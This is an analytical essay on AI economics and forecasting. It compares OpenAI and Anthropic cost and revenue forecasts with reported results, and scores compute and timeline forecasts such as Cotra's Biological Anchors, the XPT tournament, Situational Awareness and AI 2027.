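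Higher revenue can also reduce the burn. In *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, 鲍 (2026) reports that the July presentation projects revenue of about $840 billion over the five years, and thinks the lower burn partly reflects better sales than expected. The February forecast implied about $680 billion, so the extra $160 billion would offset most of the increase in compute spending. The plan is still very tight, because compute alone would cost slightly more than OpenAI's total expected revenue.

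### Does higher demand explain the higher costs?

OpenAI says it is spending more because people want more AI. "Demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today," a spokesman said in November 2025. Altman wrote that month that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk than having too much. If they are right, a cost forecast that proved too low could be a sign of success and should not be scored simply as a mistake.

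The revenue forecasts, in billions of dollars, give this argument some support:

| Revenue in | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.7 | 13 | 13.1 (actual) | 13.1 (actual) | 13.1 (actual) |
| 2026 | – | 30 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| 2027 | – | 60 | 62 | – | 105 |
| 2030 | about 174 | 200 | over 280 | 350 | – |

OpenAI has forecast its revenue far better than its costs. Its revenue forecast from the start of 2025 had an error ratio of 1.03 for that year. Its forecast for 2026, made more than a year ahead, will have a ratio of about 1.17 if the fourth quarter brings in the roughly $13 billion OpenAI needs. The accuracy of the 2025 total was partly luck. ChatGPT was on course to earn about $2 billion more than OpenAI had first expected, but the total rose by only $300 million, so the other products must have fallen well short. EMARKETER's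 *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its five-year forecasts by $26 billion for AI agents and by $5 billion for its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

Revenue came in so close to plan that it can't explain much of the cost overrun. In autumn 2025, OpenAI expected to burn 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027. The figure for 2026 is now 129%. If costs had grown in line with revenue, the percentage would have stayed about the same.

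Demand could also rise through heavier use that brings in no extra revenue. The Decoder reports that demand exceeded expectations in 2025 and that OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. OpenAI kept 33 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models, against a target of 46 cents, so running them cost 24% more per dollar of revenue than planned. But it ended the year with fewer than the billion weekly users it had wanted. The extra cost must therefore have come from how much people used the models, which counts as demand, or from the price of the capacity, which does not.

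Since February, OpenAI's projections for 2026 have risen by $5 billion for revenue and about $25 billion for cash costs. At 2025 margins, serving $5 billion of sales would cost less than $3.5 billion, so nearly all of the added cost must be for something else, such as research, new hardware products or capacity for future customers.

The strongest part of OpenAI's reply is that it is spending for future customers, since a company has to secure computing capacity before it can sell it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027 and has given investors the same forecast. For 2026 and 2027 combined, OpenAI now expects $48 billion more in revenue and about $51 billion more in cash costs than it did in February. The extra revenue would cover almost all of the extra costs. However,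 OpenAI has already spent much of the extra money for 2026, while most of the extra revenue is due in 2027.

OpenAI's revenue could conceivably triple in 2027, as it more than tripled in 2025 and has grown about 2.7-fold in 2026. But that would require average quarterly sales of $26 billion, twice what the company hopes for in the current quarter, and it has reportedly cut prices sharply to win business customers. If revenue in 2027 came to the $62 billion forecast in February and costs didn't change, OpenAI would burn $83 billion instead of $40 billion. It had a little over $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and by early December it had secured $11 billion of the $20 billion it was trying to raise.

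## Outside estimates of the compute transformative AI would need

OpenAI's projections cover what the company plans to spend, which may be far more or far less than transformative AI requires. Researchers outside the labs have tried to estimate the requirement directly. The most influential attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, one of whom was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

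Most people call her model Biological Anchors. Its first half estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The second half estimates when a developer could afford that much compute.

### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody could calculate from theory how much compute transformative AI would need, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. That computation can be counted in several ways.

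The lowest estimate is based on the computation a human brain does over one lifetime. Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models learn much less efficiently than children (GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text). She then ruled out the lowest values in the range. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of about $1 million, and she reasoned that if slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. The resulting median was 10^28 FLOP.

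The highest estimate counts the computation done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 10^4 operations per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 10^41 FLOP.

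Three more estimates start from a neural network with ten times the brain's processing power:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP. H is the horizon, which is how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A program that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while one that runs a company might wait years for it. N is the number of episodes of that length the model needs in training, which rises with the model's size. With a typical horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's median estimate of training compute is 10^31 FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10^13 episodes. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

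The sixth estimate also uses a long horizon, but its model has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a model that compact.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
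| Long horizon (hours to decades) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's personal judgments. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the middle of the combined distribution falls near the medium-horizon estimate.

### From compute to a date

The second half of the model multiplies three things that grow over time:

affordable effective compute = dollars spent on one run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

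Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. According to Epoch AI's summary of her inputs, she assumed spending would then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed about every two to three years.

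A quantity that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(1/d) a year. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, the three rates after 2025 multiply to

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5 a year

Growth before 2025 would be faster, at about 3.8-fold a year, because Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise from about $20 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the medium-horizon estimate was 10^11 times as large. Growing 3.8-fold a year for five years and then 2.5-fold a year for about twenty would produce that increase by around 2045.

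The full model's median was somewhat later, 2052, because spending eventually reaches its ceiling and the model assigns some probability to compute requirements that nobody could meet this century. Its estimate of the chance that enough compute would be affordable was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050, then moved it to 2040 in 2022.

### Scoring the growth rates

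So far we can score only the model's growth rates. In 2023 Tom Davidson, working for Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include AI speeding up AI research. John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data in 2025. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied that comparison to Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Denain and Wu's range of prices, that compute would have cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion, so Cotra's forecast of $1 billion, made five years ahead, was one of the best in the record.

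Algorithms were a different matter. Cotra had assumed that they would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved about threefold. Alexander puts the growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, against 3.6-fold assumed. Over five years the difference compounds:

(10.7 ÷ 3.6)^5 ≈ 230

By 2025, developers therefore had about 230 times as much effective compute as Cotra's model projected. Algorithms account for a factor of (3.0 ÷ 1.3)^5, or about 65. The remaining factor of 3.5 came from physical compute, partly because labs trained for longer, which the model did not include. Effective compute grew nearly as much each year as the model projected for two years.

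The 3.6 figure is slightly uncertain because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute, but it roughly matches what Cotra's inputs imply for 2020 to 2025. Compared with her slower long-run rate of 2.5, the five-year gap would be about 1,400-fold.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she thought progress on such a vague goal would be harder than progress on one benchmark. Without that adjustment, her forecast would still have been much too low, but by a factor of about 18 over five years instead of 65. Estimates of the true rate still vary widely. *Catch-Up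 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), suggests a 16- to 60-fold improvement each year for developers matching a capability that others have already reached.

The model also used a single number for each growth rate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, argued in 2022 that this made the model overconfident, and he guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed. A range for algorithmic progress would have shown readers how much the forecast date depended on it. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast.

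### Why the date doesn't settle the requirement

Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's growth rates. But Crox also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, reasoning that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024. The new growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that Cotra's original model also gives a median of about 2030 if one keeps her growth rates but swaps her distribution of compute requirements for the lower one he favors. So if transformative AI arrives in 2030, we would need to know how much compute it took before we could tell whether her growth rates or her requirements were wrong.

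The AI systems of late 2026 offer some evidence in the meantime. With algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020, a training run the size of Grok 4's would now be equivalent to a 2020 run 3^6, or 729, times as large. That is about 4 × 10^29 FLOP in the forecasting model's units, roughly 40 times the lifetime median. Few people would say that transformative AI has arrived, so the lifetime median was probably too low.

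The high estimates look worse. The long-horizon hypothesis assumes that a model must practice over vast numbers of episodes, each lasting about a year of its own experience. No lab has trained a model that way. Developers rely mainly on predicting the next word and on problems with answers that a computer can check quickly. Yet the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Skills learned on short tasks have evidently carried over to longer ones. Cotra listed this possibility in 2020 as a reason the horizon might be shorter.

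The evolution estimate now looks especially generous. By Cotra's figures, all the animals alive at one time perform about 10^25 operations per second, so Grok 4's training used as much computation as evolution did in 50 seconds. Adjusting for better algorithms raises that only to about ten hours.

None of this rules out the high estimates. A day of work is still much less than a year of it, and Cotra expected short-horizon models to write code and handle customer service without necessarily transforming the economy. But she put 35% of her weight on the long-horizon estimate or something higher, and I would struggle to find a good reason to keep that much there today.

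If we treat each hypothesis as a block, dropping that 35% would lower the middle of the distribution by only about one order of magnitude, to somewhere near the genome estimate. That is about a year of growth at recent rates.

The other disagreements also shrink when converted into years of growth. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium-horizon median in 2031, the long-horizon median in 2035 and the evolution estimate in 2038. It can't keep growing that fast for so long, because the cost of the largest run would reach 1% of US GDP in about six years. Chip supply is also a constraint. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

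### The critics and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made his own forecasts at the Singularity Institute, thought the whole method was unsound because he saw no reason why the computation in brains or in evolution should predict what a very different kind of machine would need. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, since if deep learning would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would probably invent something better first. *Bio Anchors* reproduces a paraphrase in which he predicts that, when the world has two years left, someone will publish a biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away.

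The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued more narrowly that the elaborate model was mostly a restatement of one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. He added, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the model on different grounds. As the title of his *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* suggests, he valued it for setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route, so a route that needs less compute could only bring the date forward. This defense is reasonable, but someone planning a budget needs a central estimate, which such a bound doesn't provide.

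Alexander concedes more to the critics than Karnofsky does. He thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result hinged on one or two weak inputs. He says that the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted has yet to appear, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI well before 2050. He argues that the highest and lowest of the strange anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

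A 2026 rejoinder to Alexander argued that the paradigm had in fact changed. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them work longer on each question, which takes extra compute after training. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecasting model that tracks only training compute does not capture this shift. Others replied that the gain was worth perhaps two years of progress and that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. The rejoinder seems right that something important changed, but the new systems still depend on large trained models, so this is a smaller change than the one Yudkowsky described.

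Its objection to the anchors is more convincing. A rough estimate built from several guesses works well when each guess is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give a total error of

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

No similar safeguard applies to an average of hypotheses that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. If the method that produced them has no connection to the compute AI needs, neither does their average. Alexander's point that the extremes cancel shows that the result is stable, but a stable result can still be wrong.

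### The forecasting tournament

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, predicted spending less accurately than Cotra, even though they had two more years of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs. About 30 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions.

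| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $130 million to $1.2 billion for GPT-4.5 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

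The last column gives doubling and halving times, converted from the yearly growth rates in Cottier and colleagues and in Alexander. The forecasts run for decades, so growth could still slow enough for some of them to prove accurate.

The $35 million forecast for 2024 was clearly too low, since OpenAI had already spent about $40 million on GPT-4's training run in 2022. Compared with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained largely in 2024, the forecast was too low by a factor of between 4 and 34. The superforecasters' doubling time implies that the largest training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, which labs have probably already exceeded. According to Hadshar, many of the superforecasters had multiplied current costs by a modest factor.

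The forecasters predicted algorithmic progress better than Cotra did, though their question covered only image recognition. With their answers as inputs, her model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI. It also gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the forecasters' own estimate was 3.75%. They gave a 3% chance of the same explosive economic growth by 2100, which is inconsistent with their 2070 estimate because the chance can't fall as the deadline gets later.

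### Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

The best-known forecasts since 2024 have tended to err in the other direction. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected the largest training cluster to draw about one gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars around 2026, and to draw 100 gigawatts and cost more than $1 trillion around 2030.

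He was right about the price, going by Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, but his forecast for 2030 looks much too high on current plans. OpenAI is aiming for 30 gigawatts by then across all its sites, less than a third of what he expected for a single cluster.

Aschenbrenner also expected the largest training run to use 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2027. Grok 4 used about 23 times as much as GPT-4. A training run about four times as large as Grok 4's would reach the bottom of his range, and at the recent rate of growth that could happen within the next year. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

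His clearest miss so far is on the revenue that was supposed to fund all this. He suggested that a big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Anthropic's second- and third-quarter revenues correspond to $46 billion and $68 billion a year, an error ratio of 0.5 to 0.7. That is a good result for a two-year forecast of a market that was tiny when he made it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, had a fictional leading lab release a model trained with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025 and build data centers for a run of 10^28. Based on Grok 4, the error ratio for the first figure is 0.5. No public estimate for any model comes close to the second. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The average rose to 75%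 when they weighted every prediction equally, and nearly half of the predictions were about compute, so the compute forecasts probably did better than the rest.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks when Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland expect a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best lab engineer can, only faster and more cheaply. By January 2026 their median dates had moved later, to late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. In April both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been more cautious from the start, moved its date only from 2032 to 2031. The scenario itself has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, three months from now.

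## Why the forecasts missed

The errors run in both directions, so no single cause can explain them all. OpenAI expects to burn more than five times as much cash in 2026 as it forecast in early 2025. But its founders planned for far too many staff, and Anthropic's cash flow turned positive about two years sooner than the company had expected. Some forecasts missed because the forecaster counted only part of a lab's costs.

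### What a lab pays for

A lab's yearly cost is a sum:

total cost = final training runs + experiments + serving + staff + everything else

Experiments here means all research compute outside the final runs.

OpenAI is the lab for which outsiders can fill in most of the terms. The blogger Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. The main lines appear in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Adding Epoch AI's estimate of research compute in 2024 gives this table, in billions of dollars:

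| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Experiments | 4.5 | about 9.6 |
| Other research costs, probably mostly staff | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Cost of revenue, mostly serving | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Everything else | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Total | 12.5 | 34.0 |

The first two figures for 2025 are guesses, made by splitting OpenAI's $10.59 billion of research payments to Microsoft in the same proportion as in 2024. Their sum is more reliable. Epoch AI describes the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 as roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Microsoft received $16.6 billion for research and serving combined, so the third row can't include much research compute.

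A large part of OpenAI's 2025 spending was not cash, and a founder who budgets in cash leaves such costs out. OpenAI's operating loss was $8 billion without stock pay, Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash costs, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). The accounts show a loss of $20.9 billion, so about $13 billion of the $34 billion OpenAI spent was probably non-cash. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI’s First Half Results* that stock payments to employees were already among the largest expenses in the first half of that year.

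The newest figures for staff come from Anthropic. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, so costs were about $17 billion. Staff accounted for $3.152 billion of that, or 19%, and compute and infrastructure for 53%. At least $1.9 billion of the staff cost was stock, so cash pay was at most $1.3 billion. Staff made up 15% of spending at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, the two Chinese companies that Epoch AI examined.

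In 2017, pay and benefits made up 55% of OpenAI's spending, so it was natural for its founders to plan by headcount.

Most early forecasts covered only one or two parts of the total. Lenat's 1985 estimate for Cyc counted only the people who would type in facts. Sutskever's 2017 email covered hardware and headcount but not what OpenAI would need to serve users, because it did not intend to have a product. Cotra priced only the final training run, which was all her question required.

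These omissions differ greatly in size. A perfect forecast of the cost of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have been too low by a factor of 26 compared with its total costs. Leaving out the cost of serving customers matters far less. OpenAI's 2025 costs were 1.3 times its costs excluding cost of revenue, and 1.8 times its research spending alone. A founder who didn't expect the lab to have customers could therefore have been wrong by a factor of two for that reason, but not by a factor of ten.

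### The price of one run

Suppose that a lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. It needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and at $2 an hour it pays about $140 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the upper end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, would finish the run in 29 days.

The assumed speed, 40% of the peak of Nvidia's H100, is reasonable but slightly optimistic. Denain and Wu assumed a lower speed, partly because the Chinese labs used the H800, which has the same peak but slower memory and connections between chips. At 25% of peak, the price rises to $225 million.

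Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and learns from its results, uses chips less efficiently because the model has to generate long answers as it trains. Denain and Wu put utilization here at 5% to 20%. If half of the 10^26 operations ran at 10% and the rest at 40%, the run would cost about $350 million. Some labs save money by training with 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu estimate that this raises peak chip speed about 1.5 times, which would cut the original $140 million to about $90 million.

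The price of $2 an hour is less certain. It matches Epoch AI's figure for the industry around 2024, but Anthropic paid well above contract rates for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Even at $4 an hour and with the inefficient reinforcement learning, the run would cost $700 million, or 1.4% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

OpenAI does far fewer such runs than its $50 billion could buy. At the original price of $140 million, that sum would cover about 360, or nearly one a day. In 2024 OpenAI spent about nine dollars on experiments for every dollar on final runs, because a frontier lab doesn't know in advance which of many ideas will work in a large model. It also trained several models, paid its researchers and served its users. At the 2024 ratio of 26, a single $140 million run implies $3.6 billion in total costs, so OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 would correspond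 to about nine runs of that size, or to fewer and larger ones.

Experiments also do less computation per dollar than final runs, because jobs fail, engineers stop to find bugs, and chips sit idle between runs. OpenAI put 9.6% of its research compute spending into final runs. If experiments achieved half the utilization of final runs, that 9.6% would have bought about 18% of the computation it did for research.

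Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that reasoning, since final training runs took a larger share of its research compute than of OpenAI's. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if we leave out its video models. We can't yet tell from these three companies how much money copying saves, if any.

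### Slower chips and faster algorithms

Sutskever expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year. Cottier and colleagues found that operations per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.38 a year. Over five years, that is a fivefold improvement, compared with 100,000-fold at Sutskever's rate. Anyone who used his rate to estimate the price of a fixed amount of computation five years ahead would have been too low by a factor of 20,000.

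If slow chip progress were the main reason forecasts were too low, longer-range forecasts should have larger errors, and forecasters who assumed a realistic rate of progress should have avoided them. Cotra's forecasts support this, since she was about right on both hardware prices and the cost of the largest training run. Sutskever's email also supports it, but mainly through his dates for new capabilities, since the spending path implied by his $10 billion figure was fairly accurate.

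Slower chip progress than expected doesn't explain the errors in OpenAI's recent forecasts. Less than two years ahead, OpenAI underestimated its 2026 cash burn by a factor of 5.6, and chips could not have fallen nearly that far behind expectations in that time.

Faster chips also probably would not have made labs spend less. Compute in the largest training runs grew about 4.4-fold a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025. If operations per dollar had improved tenfold a year, labs could have matched that growth while cutting the cost of the largest run by more than half each year, but they would more likely have trained much bigger models.

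Algorithms improved faster than outsiders assumed, which pushes the errors in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's data imply roughly a threefold gain a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated about sixfold. Cotra assumed about 1.3-fold in her model. Over five years, these rates compound to about 243-fold, 7,800-fold and less than fourfold. The first two estimates differ widely, but both are far above Cotra's assumption.

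Better algorithms should make forecasts of the resources needed to reach a fixed capability too high. Consistent with this, Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, and models that run on a home graphics card reach a given frontier level within about a year. But better algorithms alone should also have made labs' bills smaller than forecast, and OpenAI's bills have been much larger than it forecast.

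Economists have a standard way to reconcile falling prices with rising bills. Effective compute gets cheaper each year by the hardware gain times the algorithmic gain, which is 1.38 × 3, or about 4.1-fold. The cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year, so the quantity of effective compute in them grew about 2.4 × 4.1, or 9.9-fold. The responsiveness of quantity to price, called the elasticity of demand, is then

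log 9.9 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 1.6

When this number is above 1, buyers spend more in total as the price falls. Assuming sixfold algorithmic progress instead gives about 1.4, so the conclusion holds even after a large change in the least certain input. A forecaster who knew only that AI would get cheaper could easily have wrongly predicted that spending would fall.

The calculation attributes all of the growth to cheaper compute. Labs also had more money each year, and some would have spent more even if prices had not fallen.

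### Rivals and available money

A lab's spending may depend on how much money it can raise as well as on what its research needs. If so, its spending should jump after it raises money, and a lab with poor access to capital should spend less than a lab with better access and equally promising research.

OpenAI mostly fits the pattern of spending following funding. As a nonprofit it spent $51.5 million in 2018, almost exactly what donors gave it. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that it closed a $122 billion funding round in early 2026. By December, its forecast of that year's cash burn had risen from $25 billion to $45 billion. The timing is weak evidence that the funding caused the increase, since investors may have put in the money because OpenAI had told them it would need more.

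Anthropic is the obvious exception. By October it had spent only a small part of what investors gave it. It still held $131 billion, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million.

A company's cash reserves can raise its costs before it spends them, though. Tully counts $630 billion in compute contracts for Anthropic, 70% of which it can't cancel, and few suppliers would sign such contracts with a company that had no reserves. Anthropic has also begun to buy chips for some data centers instead of renting them. Tully estimates that chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a center's cost. If Anthropic's spending follows its capital, it lags by years.

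The effect of rivalry is easier to see in salaries. When OpenAI raised its founding salaries to compete with DeepMind, the researchers' skills had not changed, so the entire increase came from competition.

A lead in models disappears quickly. A company can't rely on one good model for long if free ones soon match it, and Epoch AI concludes that companies must keep developing better models or compete on something else. A founder who budgeted for reaching a given capability once would have missed the cost of developing a better model every year.

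But rivalry can also make an individual training run smaller. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 with more compute but chose not to because it would have taken longer and OpenAI was under market pressure. Competition probably leads labs to train more often and run more experiments, with less time for each model.

Labs also compete for chips with companies that aren't trying to build AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but their AI labs may use only half of that, with the rest going to cloud customers and systems that recommend videos or posts. A lab can therefore forecast its own needs correctly and still get prices wrong because of extra demand from other users.

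### The cost of having users

The most flattering explanation for the cost overruns is that the products were more popular than expected, and the labs needed more chips to serve hundreds of millions of users. If so, early forecasts should be accurate for research costs and too low only for serving costs, and revenue should rise along with the extra costs.

OpenAI spent two and a half times as much on research in 2025 as on serving its users. Its entire cost of revenue that year comes to about $8 for each weekly user. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million pay for a subscription.

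Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's costs rose by $21.5 billion:

| | Increase, in billions of dollars | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 11.4 | 53% |
| Cost of revenue | 4.9 | 23% |
| Sales and marketing | 4.6 | 21% |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 3% |

Serving costs account for less than a quarter of the increase. Marketing added nearly as much, and it is hard to argue that demand forced the company to spend more on marketing.

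Anthropic shows that a lab can serve far more customers without losing control of its costs. In September 2025, 950 businesses were paying it more than $100,000 a year, and by the time of the prospectus 11,900 were. Tully reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That spending includes research, so these figures don't measure the profit margin on serving customers, but they do show that revenue grew much faster than spending on compute.

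Demand causes trouble when it arrives before the capacity to meet it. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, and that its revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72. It had an operating loss of $567 million, and would have broken even if it had paid 12% less for the short-term compute. Users did push costs above plan, but the mistake was in the revenue forecast, which led Anthropic to pay higher prices for compute.

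The founding budgets left out the cost of serving users, which explains why the labs' later totals look so different. It explains little of the miss on research, which is still the larger part of their costs. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, or 57% of its total costs. OpenAI's share in 2025 was 56%.

### Numbers meant to persuade

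People often publicize cost forecasts because they want money, staff or attention, so whether a forecast is too high or too low should depend on its audience. A founder trying to impress recruits has a reason to announce a large budget, while a company trying to reassure investors has a reason to forecast modest losses and an early profit. Comparing public forecasts with the ones people used in private would test this.

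The OpenAI pledge is the clearest case. Altman and Brockman privately planned for $100 million, which was close to what the lab spent in its first three years, but they announced $1 billion.

More recent gaps between internal and public figures are smaller. In February 2026, OpenAI's internal forecast of compute costs was 11% above its public target. One would expect a company that wanted to reassure investors to publish the lower figure, but the difference is far too small to explain why OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn multiplied.

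Stan, however, writes that OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 against an internal target of $10 billion. The forecast reported at the start of that year was $12.7 billion. OpenAI therefore beat the internal target by 30% but almost exactly matched the reported forecast. The internal target may be older than the forecast. Managers may also have set a goal they expected to beat, in which case an internal target doesn't necessarily show what the company expected.

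OpenAI's projected surplus for 2030 stayed near $40 billion while everything else in the forecast changed, which is the best recent sign that a company chose a number for its effect. Forecasts seem much more reliable when the company expects someone to check them soon. For example, Anthropic's revenue projection for a single quarter was within 6% of the result.

Some forecasts that were not meant to persuade funders also had large errors. Cotra was not raising money for a lab, yet her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Brockman's private notes set a ceiling for OpenAI's 2018 spending that was nearly three times what it spent.

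### Optimism

Optimism should make forecasts too favorable no matter who they are written for, so that costs run over, products arrive late and revenue falls short. People who plan dams and railways are known for cost overruns and delays.

Technical predictions fit this very well. Sutskever (on Dota and robotics), Lenat (on data entry for Cyc) and Yudkowsky (on smarter-than-human AI) all expected progress sooner than it came. They were usually writing to colleagues or allies, and they seem to have believed what they wrote.

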